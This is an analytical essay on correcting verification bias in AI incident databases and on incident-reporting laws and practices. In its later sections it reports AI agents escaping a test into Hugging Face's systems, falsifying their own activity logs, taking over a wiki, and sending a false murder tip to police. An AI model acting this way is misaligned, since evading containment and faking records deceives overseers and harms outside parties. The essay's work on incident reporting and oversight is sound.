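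In their example, 500 people have a scan. It looks abnormal for 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. The other 400 scans look normal, but 40 of those people have a biopsy anyway, and 5 have cancer. The scan picked up 50 of the 55 cancers that the biopsies found, or 91%. But 25 people with abnormal scans and 360 with normal scans never had a biopsy. If cancer is as common among them as among the biopsied people with the same scan result, the scan picked up about 67 cancers and missed about 50, so it catches only 57%.

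### Weighting the checked reports

Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports of AI failures. Its editors check half of the striking reports but only one in twenty of the ordinary ones.

| | Reports | Checked | Confirmed | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Ordinary | 800 | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 76 | 54% |

The raw confirmed share of 54% is a poor estimate for the whole database, because striking reports make up 71% of the checked reports but only 20% of all reports.

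The Begg–Greenes correction, an early method from medical testing, fills in the missing results for each group:

1. Of the 100 unchecked striking reports, 40% are presumably true, which adds 40 to the 40 already confirmed.
2. Of the 760 unchecked ordinary reports, 90% are presumably true, which adds 684 to the 36 already confirmed.
3. The total is 80 + 720 = 800 true reports, or 80% of the database.

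*Inverse-probability weighting* gives the same answer. It weights each checked report by 1 divided by its chance of being checked, so that the report also represents the unchecked ones like it. Striking reports had a one-in-two chance of being checked, so each counts as 2, while ordinary reports had a one-in-twenty chance, so each counts as 20. The estimate is (40 × 2 + 36 × 20)/1,000, or 80%.

When the choice of what to check depends on many traits, such as the report's language, age and source, the Begg–Greenes correction needs some checked reports for every combination of traits. Weighting needs only an estimate of each report's chance of being checked, which a statistical model can supply. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) compared these methods and several others on data from simulated and real patients, and found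 that most gave similar results. In one of the real data sets, 90% of the 900 patients had never had a biopsy, close to the 86% of reports left unchecked here.

The correction leaves the confirmed shares within the two groups at 40% and 90%, but it changes the share of true reports that are striking. Before the correction, 40 of the 76 confirmed reports are striking, or 53%. After it, 80 of 800 true reports are, or 10%.

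### What the correction assumes

Both methods assume that, within each group, the checked reports resemble the unchecked ones. If the editors chose which reports to check at random within each group, only chance can make the two sets differ. But if they picked the reports that looked easiest to confirm, the estimate can be badly wrong.

Suppose 200 of the 800 ordinary reports come with court documents and the other 600 are bare complaints. The editors checked 36 of the documented reports and confirmed 35, but checked only four of the complaints and confirmed one. If we estimate each group separately, about 194 of the documented reports and 150 of the complaints are true. Adding the 80 true striking reports brings the total to 424, so the corrected share of true reports falls from 80% to 42%.

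This finer correction is sounder but very imprecise, because each complaint the editors checked now counts as 150. If they had confirmed 34 documented reports and two complaints, the estimate would have been 57%. Cronin and Vickers warn about the same weakness. In their simulation of a screening programme for 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the definitive check, the corrected result was about as precise as one from a study of 100 people.

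de Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test the assumption with the data at hand, because it concerns reasons for checking that nobody recorded. They advise researchers to collect as much information as they can about what might influence the choice, and to compare the checked cases with the unchecked ones. For AI reports, editors could write down why they picked each one. This takes a few seconds at the time and may be impossible to reconstruct a year later.

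A different error arises if the editors check the two groups by different standards. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether patients who could straighten an injured elbow could safely skip an X-ray. Patients who failed the test were supposed to have an X-ray, while those who passed got a follow-up phone call. Some who passed had an X-ray anyway, and their results suggested that the test was worse at ruling out fractures than the study had reported.

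The editors of an AI database might likewise confirm an ordinary report if the company doesn't deny it, but require complete logs for a striking one. Suppose only half of the 36 confirmed ordinary reports would pass the stricter check. The confirmed share for ordinary reports would then fall to 45%, just above the 40% for striking reports, and the difference in standards would explain nearly all of the apparent trade-off. The editors could estimate how many ordinary reports would pass by applying the strict check to a random sample of them.

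### Bounds without the assumption

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades on what researchers can learn from incomplete data without assuming anything about the missing part. According to Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the assumption that missing results resemble the known ones is rarely credible when researchers merely observe what happens. His alternative starts from an identity:

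share true = (share true among checked × fraction checked) + (share true among unchecked × fraction unchecked)

In the example, the only unknown is the share of true reports among the unchecked. If all 860 unchecked reports are false, only the 76 confirmed ones are true, or 7.6% of the database. If all 860 are true, the total is 936, or 93.6%. The gap between these bounds is 86 percentage points, the same as the share of reports that nobody checked. Adding more reports would not narrow the gap unless the editors also checked a larger share of the database.

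The same calculation for each group shows that between 20% and 70% of the striking reports are true, and between 4.5% and 99.5% of the ordinary ones. These ranges overlap, so without the assumption we can't say which group is more often true. If further checks turned out like the earlier ones, checking the remaining 100 striking reports would show that 40% of that group were true. The editors would then have to check about 360 ordinary reports in all to prove that more than 40% of the ordinary ones were true.

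Manski mentions that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, later dismissed its results as too wide to be useful. A range from 7.6% to 93.6% is little help to someone deciding whether to trust the database, but it shows that the 80% figure comes much more from the assumption than from the checks.

A weaker assumption can give a narrower range. An editor who has read the unchecked reports might feel sure that between 60% and 95% of the ordinary ones are true, and between 20% and 50% of the striking ones. The share of true reports in the whole database would then be between 55% and 85%. Readers who disagree with those limits can use their own.

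Manski describes another way to narrow the range, with an example of three doctors whose patients have the same chance of survival. Their incomplete records put that chance at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. Only 50–60% fits all three. Similarly, a database could divide its reports at random among three editors and let each decide which to check. The true share should be nearly the same in all three sets of reports, so the overlap of their ranges would be narrower than at least some of the ranges themselves.

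*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends Manski's bounds for incidents that never reach a database. These are much harder to correct for than unchecked reports, because nobody knows how many there are, while the editors know how many reports they left unchecked.

### Which reports to check

Random selection within each group makes the weighted estimate fair, but its precision also depends on how the editors divide their 140 checks. The best division for estimating the overall share is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives each group checks in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary. For results that are either true or false, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share that are true:

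- Striking: 200 × √(0.4 × 0.6) = 98
- Ordinary: 800 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 240

Striking reports should therefore get 98/338 of the checks, or about 41, and ordinary reports the other 99, which is roughly the reverse of what the editors did. Striking reports get more than a fifth of the checks because their results are harder to predict, but ordinary reports still get most of them because there are so many more ordinary reports.

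| How the editors divide 140 checks | Striking | Ordinary | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 100 | 40 | ±7.4 points |
| Equally | 70 | 70 | ±5.7 points |
| In proportion to group size | 28 | 112 | ±5.3 points |
| Neyman allocation | 41 | 99 | ±5.2 points |

If the editors kept the division in the first row, they would need about 260 checks to match the precision of Neyman allocation with 140. But dividing the checks in proportion to group size works almost as well as Neyman allocation, and it doesn't require knowing the standard deviations in advance.

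The editors can learn the standard deviations only by checking reports. If they start with five ordinary reports, there is a 59% chance that all five are true. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and under the formula they would never check another ordinary report. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing each new case using standard deviations drawn at random from those that are still plausible. In a test on real online comments, this method came within about 8% of the best possible result. Rules that treated the early estimates as exact could do more than ten times worse if they started from very few cases.

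An AI model's guesses about which reports are true could replace the early checks, but this may not help much. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) tested the idea on human ratings of AI answers. Dividing the work according to a model's scores reduced the squared error by 3% with one model and 7% with another on the same data. It can also make estimates worse, depending on the data and the model.

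Morikawa and colleagues also give a version for unequal costs, which divides each group's allocation by the square root of the cost of a check. If a striking report costs four times as much to check as an ordinary one, perhaps because someone has to read through an agent's logs, then a budget large enough for 140 ordinary checks should be spent on about 16 striking reports and 76 ordinary ones.

#### When to favour striking reports anyway

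All of this assumes the aim is to estimate the share of true reports. If the aim is to catch dangerous failures early, the editors should also consider the harm from missing one. In the example, a check on a striking report confirms it 40% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary report. Checking the striking report is still the better choice if missing a true one would do more than 2.25 times as much harm (0.9/0.4) as missing a true ordinary one. Missing a report of an agent that can break out of its test environment could easily do thousands of times as much harm as missing a report of a wrong refund.

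Manski makes a related complaint about medical trials. They usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one and a 10–20% chance of rejecting one that is better, regardless of how much harm each mistake would do to patients.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives priority to severe crashes, which are not necessarily surprising ones. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes its crash reporting order as an early-warning mechanism. Companies must report the most severe crashes of automated vehicles within five days and lesser ones monthly. The regulator no longer requires reports of some minor collisions because, in its experience, they seldom help an investigation. Dropping these reports is reasonable for an early warning, but it makes the data less suitable for estimating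 how often automated vehicles crash.

Editors can pursue both aims if they record how they chose each report. They might check all 60 of the most alarming reports and a random 80 of the remaining 940. Each of the 60 would count as 1 because it represents only itself, and each of the 80 would count as 11.75 (940 ÷ 80).

### From a share to a failure rate

A corrected share of 80% means that about 800 of the 1,000 reports are true. It is not the rate at which AI systems fail, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks. If people used the systems for 10 million tasks that year, 800 failures would be 80 per million tasks. If there were 1,200 true reports from 30 million tasks the next year, the rate would have halved to 40 per million. Both are minimum rates, because weighting corrects for unchecked reports but not for unreported failures.

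Errors in the denominator matter just as much. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) explains that early official figures for the share of infected people who died were probably too high because they left out untested infected people. Figures for AI use are often guesses because the companies that have the data seldom publish it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* concludes that the most direct way to get usage figures is to work with the organisations that run the systems.

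Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and *exposure*, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, separately for two periods. They then sort the result into one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

An escalating problem needs an urgent response, and a concentrating one needs measures to protect the people still exposed. The labels describe only the direction of change, so a problem can be labeled mitigating while the total harm grows, as long as exposure grows faster than the harm.

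Reported driverless car crashes in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. The crash rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles.

The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from Waymo's figures. They averaged two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of them would give about 234 million or 137 million miles, and a rate of 4.4 or 7.5. Both rates are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds with either estimate.

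To express such doubts, the analysts give each estimate a range, draw thousands of random values from the ranges, and count how often each category comes up. They make an adjustment when the direction of a trend is unclear. The probability of being classed as mitigating is 91% for driverless cars but only 59% for chatbot conversations about self-harm. The analysts choose the ranges, so these percentages depend partly on their judgement.

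They decline to classify a problem if they can't tell whether harm is growing faster than exposure. If no data support even a rough estimate, they ask experts for a plausible range, and they also decline if the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom or the experts can't agree.

Investment scams that use deepfakes (fake video, images or voices made with AI) show why this is sensible. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025 described between 23 and 970,166 victims. The FBI had better figures, which showed complaints about all investment fraud rising from about 48,000 to 73,000 in a year. But most victims never complain, and scammers don't disclose how many people they target. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, but they leave the problem unclassified.

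### When a trend survives bias

A database can miss most incidents and still show the right trend, provided it always misses the same proportion. If it records 5% of 10,000 incidents one year and 5% of 20,000 the next, its count doubles from 500 to 1,000, just as the true number did. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they say that stable biases cancel out. But if the database records only 2% in the second year, perhaps because journalists have lost interest in the subject, its count falls to 400 even though the true number doubled.

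Biases that are stable for each kind of incident may still not cancel out if the mix of incidents changes. For example, if a database always records 60% of striking incidents and 20% of ordinary ones, the share of all incidents it records will rise when striking incidents make up more of the total.

| | Striking incidents | Ordinary incidents | All incidents | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 240 |
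| Second year | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 320 |

The recorded total rises by a third although the number of incidents hasn't changed. Separate trends for striking and ordinary incidents would show what happened.

Reporting delays are easier to correct. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases typically date incidents by when someone reported them, days to months after they happened. The count for the most recent period is therefore always too low. If only 60% of incidents usually reach the database within three months, and it has 30 from the latest quarter, the estimated final total is 30/0.6, or 50. This is the same weighting as before, but it uses the chance that an incident has been reported instead of the chance that a report is checked. The correction works as long as the delays stay about the same.

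The same paper uses Google search data to separate real increases in harm from bursts of publicity. This could overcorrect, because people also search more when AI systems fail more. Company figures are also ambiguous. Trout and colleagues note that the number of accounts Anthropic bans depends partly on how much it invests in detecting misuse, so the number could rise even if misuse doesn't.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that new requirements took effect on 16 June 2025, in the middle of the second year that Mengesha and colleagues compared. Companies no longer had to report a minor collision if another vehicle hit the driverless car and the damage was unlikely to exceed $1,000. When several companies were involved in a crash, usually only one still had to report it. Both changes would lower the count even if the cars drove as before.

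The new rules could explain the whole fall in the crash rate only if they removed about 740 reports in six and a half months. That seems like a lot compared with the 1,021 that remained for the whole year, so the rate probably did fall. But the 91% probability is too high, because it depends on the crash counts being accurate to within about 10%. A fairer comparison would count only crashes that companies had to report under both sets of rules, such as those in which an air bag went off.

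## How to change what gets reported and investigated

Weighting the existing reports cannot recover those that nobody made, such as one about the nurse who lost a flat because a program mixed up her debts with a stranger's. Getting those reports requires rules about what companies must report, reasons for people to come forward, and records that last until someone looks at them.

Such measures can weaken any trade-off between how striking a report is and how reliable it is. Some bring in dull, reliable reports that journalists would ignore. Others make striking reports easier to check by releasing evidence that would otherwise stay on a company's servers.

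### What the law makes companies report

Unlike the US order on driverless car crashes, which brings in many minor collisions, the newer laws on advanced AI start with catastrophes.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most powerful ones. All three define a reportable incident in the same way (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must use deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to draw out that behaviour, and the episode must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

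The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems, is a good case for judging these laws because it was both striking and well documented. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the first two conditions were arguably met. The third looked hardest to meet because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

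Later that month, after the official had answered, outside investigators publicly reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is good evidence of deception. This evidence might not have changed the official's answer, because the third condition remained. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though reports are meant to start the investigation.

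California would learn little even from a reportable incident, because the report needs to contain little more than a date and a brief summary. Companies have 15 days to report, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and in some cases 24 hours to tell law enforcement, according to one by the California State Assembly. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Those summaries are confidential, according to another analysis by the California Legislature.

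The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, says that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report about the German wiki its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the takeover killed nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure and did no obvious serious damage to property, so the Act may not have required a report.

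OpenAI had reasons to report anyway. The EU can fine such companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and the code of practice OpenAI signed states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". The press had also covered the wiki takeover by the time the Commission confirmed it had received the report, though the Commission would not say when the report had arrived. A company might be less willing to report an ambiguous event that nobody else had noticed.

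In October 2026, after Anthropic told the US federal government about the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, demanded that companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", in a statement published by Curi and colleagues. It said disclosure was "not optional" but named no penalty and did not define an incident. The task force formally adopted its charter the following week (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

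A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices with a much more useful definition. A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. Episodes in which an attacker directed the agent belong in another category. The practices also cover near misses, and the agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes.

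| Rule | What calls for a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Actual harm, or deception that shows a higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days | State officials | Below the threshold, according to an official |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm | Without undue delay | The AI Office | OpenAI notified the EU |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | The government, and in Anthropic's case also the public | Would count |
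| Federal agencies' practices | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Three federal agencies | Would count |

Only the last of these would both bring in dull reports and make striking ones checkable, and companies are free to ignore it.

#### Near misses

A reporting threshold based on severity misses most warnings. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If the same were true of AI, a law that required reports only of harmful events could miss up to 300 warnings for each event reported. GovAI therefore recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, and of incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal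 use.

A low reporting threshold could give officials more reports than they can handle. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by asking for a short notice about many kinds of event and detailed answers about only a few. Less urgent events could go in a periodic report.

The wording of reporting rules also has to be precise, because companies look for loopholes. Wei and Heim describe how some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies then didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

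### Why pilots report dull mistakes

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina recalls mistakenly flying through a corner of controlled airspace in California. The controller had said to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction, and Accascina heard "cleared". Nothing happened, and no newspaper would have printed the story, but the mistake went into a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975.

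The system works like this:

1. The pilot reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does.
2. NASA removes the details that would identify the pilot.
3. With some exceptions, the FAA agrees not to use the report against the pilot. Prompt reporting also earns limited immunity for an accidental violation.
4. NASA publishes the anonymised reports in a database, and the lessons in bulletins that any pilot can read.

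Someone who takes a story to a journalist has to make it interesting. Offering people immunity for reporting their mistakes gives them just as much reason to report the boring ones, and because most mistakes are boring, most of the reports are too.

The immunity is valuable partly because controllers may have seen the plane on radar. A reader commenting on CircleID's article points out that nobody has a comparable view of AI companies, which could stay silent. An AI version would therefore attract more reports if companies thought somebody else might discover an incident first, as Hugging Face did.

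These reports are candid but not necessarily reliable in the sense used here. Few people would invent a mistake of their own, though they might blame the radio for a message they missed because they weren't listening. A recording could show what happened, but once NASA has removed the identifying details, outsiders can't tell which recording to ask for. A confidential system for AI might therefore fill a database with ordinary events supported only by one person's account. If raters scored the evidence strictly, the trade-off could disappear because the dull reports would be as poorly documented as the striking ones.

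The number of reports also can't show how often pilots make mistakes. Suppose pilots commit 1,000 airspace violations in a year and report 300 of them. The FAA then raises its penalties. Pilots take more care and commit 800 the next year, but immunity is now worth more to them, so they report 400. Reports have risen by a third even though violations have fallen by a fifth. Several people may also report the same event. To calculate the rate of violations, researchers would need to know what share of them pilots report, as well as the number of flights.

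Researchers can estimate that share for some events. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated the FAA received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. At least ten other systems supplemented the main reporting system, and air traffic staff added details to existing reports.

#### Keeping reports confidential and lessons public

One objection to confidential reporting is that the public never sees the evidence. Accascina raises it about the Shared AI Findings Exchange, an industry proposal from the Linux Foundation that would let governments take part only as observers. Companies might then withhold a finding because it was embarrassing and cite safety as the reason. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but publishing the lessons by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone other than the company can review.

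Keeping the source of a report anonymous is harder in AI than in aviation. A report about a pilot who misheard an instruction could have come from any of thousands of people, but a report about an unreleased model that broke into another company could have come from only a handful of developers. Grouping incidents together would better protect the developers' identities, but outsiders could not check a lesson drawn from ten unnamed cases, so they would again have to take the most surprising lessons on trust.

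Information that companies share only with each other is even less useful to the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but finds it unclear how the agreement is used.

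### How nine industries do it

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine industries where accidents can be serious. They found that few reporting systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible, though in theory one system could do both. The two goals can conflict because learning depends on people reporting without fear of a fine, and holding companies responsible may require fines. Aviation deals with this by running several systems side by side.

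In the table, the last column is a judgement about what each feature might do for AI reports, not a finding of theirs.

| Industry | Notable feature | Likely effect for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Confidential reports, compulsory accident reports and separate investigators | More dull reports, and better evidence for striking ones |
| Rail | A copy of NASA's system that few companies joined | Little effect unless companies want it |
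| Nuclear power | National systems pass events with general lessons to an international one | Better evidence for striking reports |
| Pharmaceuticals | One main system with different forms for different reporters | More dull reports |
| Healthcare | Compulsory reports of severe harm, plus reports from staff, patients and families | More dull reports |
| Pesticides | Farm workers, poison centres, doctors and laboratories all contribute | Independent support for both kinds |
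| Cybersecurity | At least 45 federal requirements from 22 agencies | Many reports that are hard to combine |
| Dams | Engineers, government programmes and private collections share a database | Better evidence, if companies take part |
| Workplace safety | Proposals for a standard format that companies could share | Reports that are easier to compare |

NASA's design may not work in every industry. NASA also runs the rail reporting system, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI companies may also be hard to recruit, because they compete fiercely, keep technical details secret and have hardly any unions among their staff. Unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

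Mandatory reporting can make up for some of this. One analysis estimated that manufacturers sent 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law required them to. But a duty to report also gives a company a reason not to write things down. Wei and Heim note that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty to report, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. A reporting law therefore works best with a separate duty to keep evidence.

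### Which records to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator would need to work out why an AI agent misbehaved:

- **Activity logs:** the agent's instructions, the web pages and other material it read, its written reasoning, and its actions, all with times.
- **System records:** the exact version of the model, its settings, and what the developer had changed since the previous version.
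- **Tool records:** which programs and accounts the agent could use, what it tried to do with them, and any errors they returned.

If an agent pays the same supplier twice, the activity log might show that it sent the second payment after an error message. The tool records could show that the bank had accepted the first payment but failed to confirm it, so the agent had no evidence that the payment had gone through. If the confirmation did arrive, an investigator could rerun the task with the same version of the model to see whether it often overlooks such messages. According to Ezell and colleagues, databases built from the news contain none of these records.

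They recommend putting a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the full records for investigators. Deciding how long to keep those records is difficult. In 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers have nothing stored.

Keeping logs for thirty days can be far too short. An Anthropic model sent the false murder tip to Philadelphia police in July 2026, but as Hoefer recounts, Anthropic did not detect it until late September. The model sent the tip during Anthropic's own testing, so the limit for customers may not have applied. If a customer's agent had sent it, the log might have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

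Keeping every conversation for years would seriously intrude on privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing them longer where incidents are more likely or could do more harm, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This is a sensible compromise, but it will miss failures in places nobody thought risky, probably including some of the most surprising ones.

Logs also need protection from the agents they describe. The agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified some of their logs, so at least one copy of each log has to be kept where the agent cannot write to it.

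The main benefit of keeping records is that striking reports can be checked, since those get most of the scrutiny. Keeping records does not bring in new reports.

### Who investigates, and which cases

Companies still choose what to disclose, which weakens all of this. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had breached, and disclosures by AI firms. A company that invites outsiders in can still limit what they see. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded.

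GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules do not require them. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already proposed a permanent agency to carry out such investigations, alongside compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States and cannot regulate or fine anyone. It lets outside parties take part, so companies have a reason to cooperate: they gain access to what it finds.

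An investigator still has to hear about the incident. California's law protects employees who report certain risks, but not contractors, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's rules allow penalties of up to 3%. Random inspections of a company's logs would be a stronger check, because the company could not choose which logs the inspectors saw.

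GovAI also recommends more reliable *agent attribution*, meaning ways to tell which agent did something and who was running it. This would help with dull events as well as striking ones. If agents had to identify themselves, the State Department could have found the 20 visa applications without Anthropic's help.

Investigators can't take every case, and publicity is a bad way to choose among them. In the collection of posts on X about AI scheming, one in eight of the credible posts described the same incident of deleted emails. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting rules should instead favour what is most likely to change people's understanding of the risks, including unexpected events, signs of dangerous capabilities and security failures. They would also let regulators stop asking about a kind of event once the regulators understand it well.

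This is a much better rule than publicity, but it still favours surprising reports, so a register that followed it would overrepresent striking incidents. Investigators could offset this by also taking a random sample of ordinary reports.

Investigators can learn a lot from ordinary cases too. If the program that rejected the nurse matches people by surname and date of birth, it may have confused thousands of other tenants with strangers, and one investigation could help all of them. Investigators may learn much less from an agent that has already published its rant and whose owner has published its instructions.

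### Lawsuits and the impasse

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to build and share their own incident collections. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor writes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped, and that the effort is probably at an impasse.

Companies know the most about their failures, but legal risk is the main thing that discourages them from reporting them. A written account of how a product hurt someone could become evidence in that person's lawsuit. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Governments could collect the reports instead, but this would be politically difficult because the evidence could cost powerful companies money.

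McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they have collected reports of these for decades and few people object. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9333, would define types of AI incident and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security is probably the easiest route, but governments would then collect reports of break-ins and hijacked agents long before reports of wrong credit checks. That could leave them with striking, well-documented incidents and few ordinary ones for comparison.

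Companies may already have a large supply of dull reports. McGregor says many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without calling anything a harm. A complaint is weak evidence by itself, but the company can compare it with its logs. If a company let a regulator check a random sample of complaints, the regulator could estimate how often ordinary failures happened among customers who complained, without waiting for one to become news.

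Another way round the impasse is a *safe harbour*, which protects companies that report early and honestly. GovAI recommends trying one. Fear of lawsuits matters in medicine, where 72% of physicians in a survey cited by Wei and Heim said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US government would not act as a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Emergent later reported, in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, that the Super Intelligence Force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent is a software vendor, so this is weak evidence of a change in policy.

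The two positions are compatible if the government protects the report but still holds the company responsible for the harm. A regulator could promise not to fine a company over what it admits, while leaving its victims free to sue. But the victims may need the report to win. If a letting agency's confidential admission were the only proof that its program had confused the nurse with a stranger, keeping it out of court could leave her with no case. Stronger protection will lead companies to admit more, but it will also make their admissions less useful to the people they harmed.

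### Those outside the laws

The nurse would get little help from the frontier laws in any case. California's lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, according to the California State Assembly. Smaller companies whose models meet that minimum still have some duties, but a firm that sells tenant screening to letting agencies would almost certainly have none.

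Small models can also do serious harm, according to a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell that Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The original developer of such a model usually can't see what people do with it, so a law aimed only at developers would miss such an incident even if every developer were completely honest.

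The memo proposes judging risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. It also proposes collecting reports from everyone in the chain from developer to user, and warns that New York's law gives some parties a reason not to report. Making reporting less burdensome and tightening the rules on conflicts of interest could help, but Matias and Zhang point out that there are no agreed standards for what an incident report should contain. Without such standards, collecting reports from more people could produce many more reports that can't be compared.

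Small firms can't be expected to write a root-cause analysis of every mistake, but they could keep complaints and related records. Many dull reports would start as such complaints. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority.

The nurse would first need to know she had something to complain about, so the simplest way to get her case reported would be to require the letting agency to tell her that a program had rejected her, and why.
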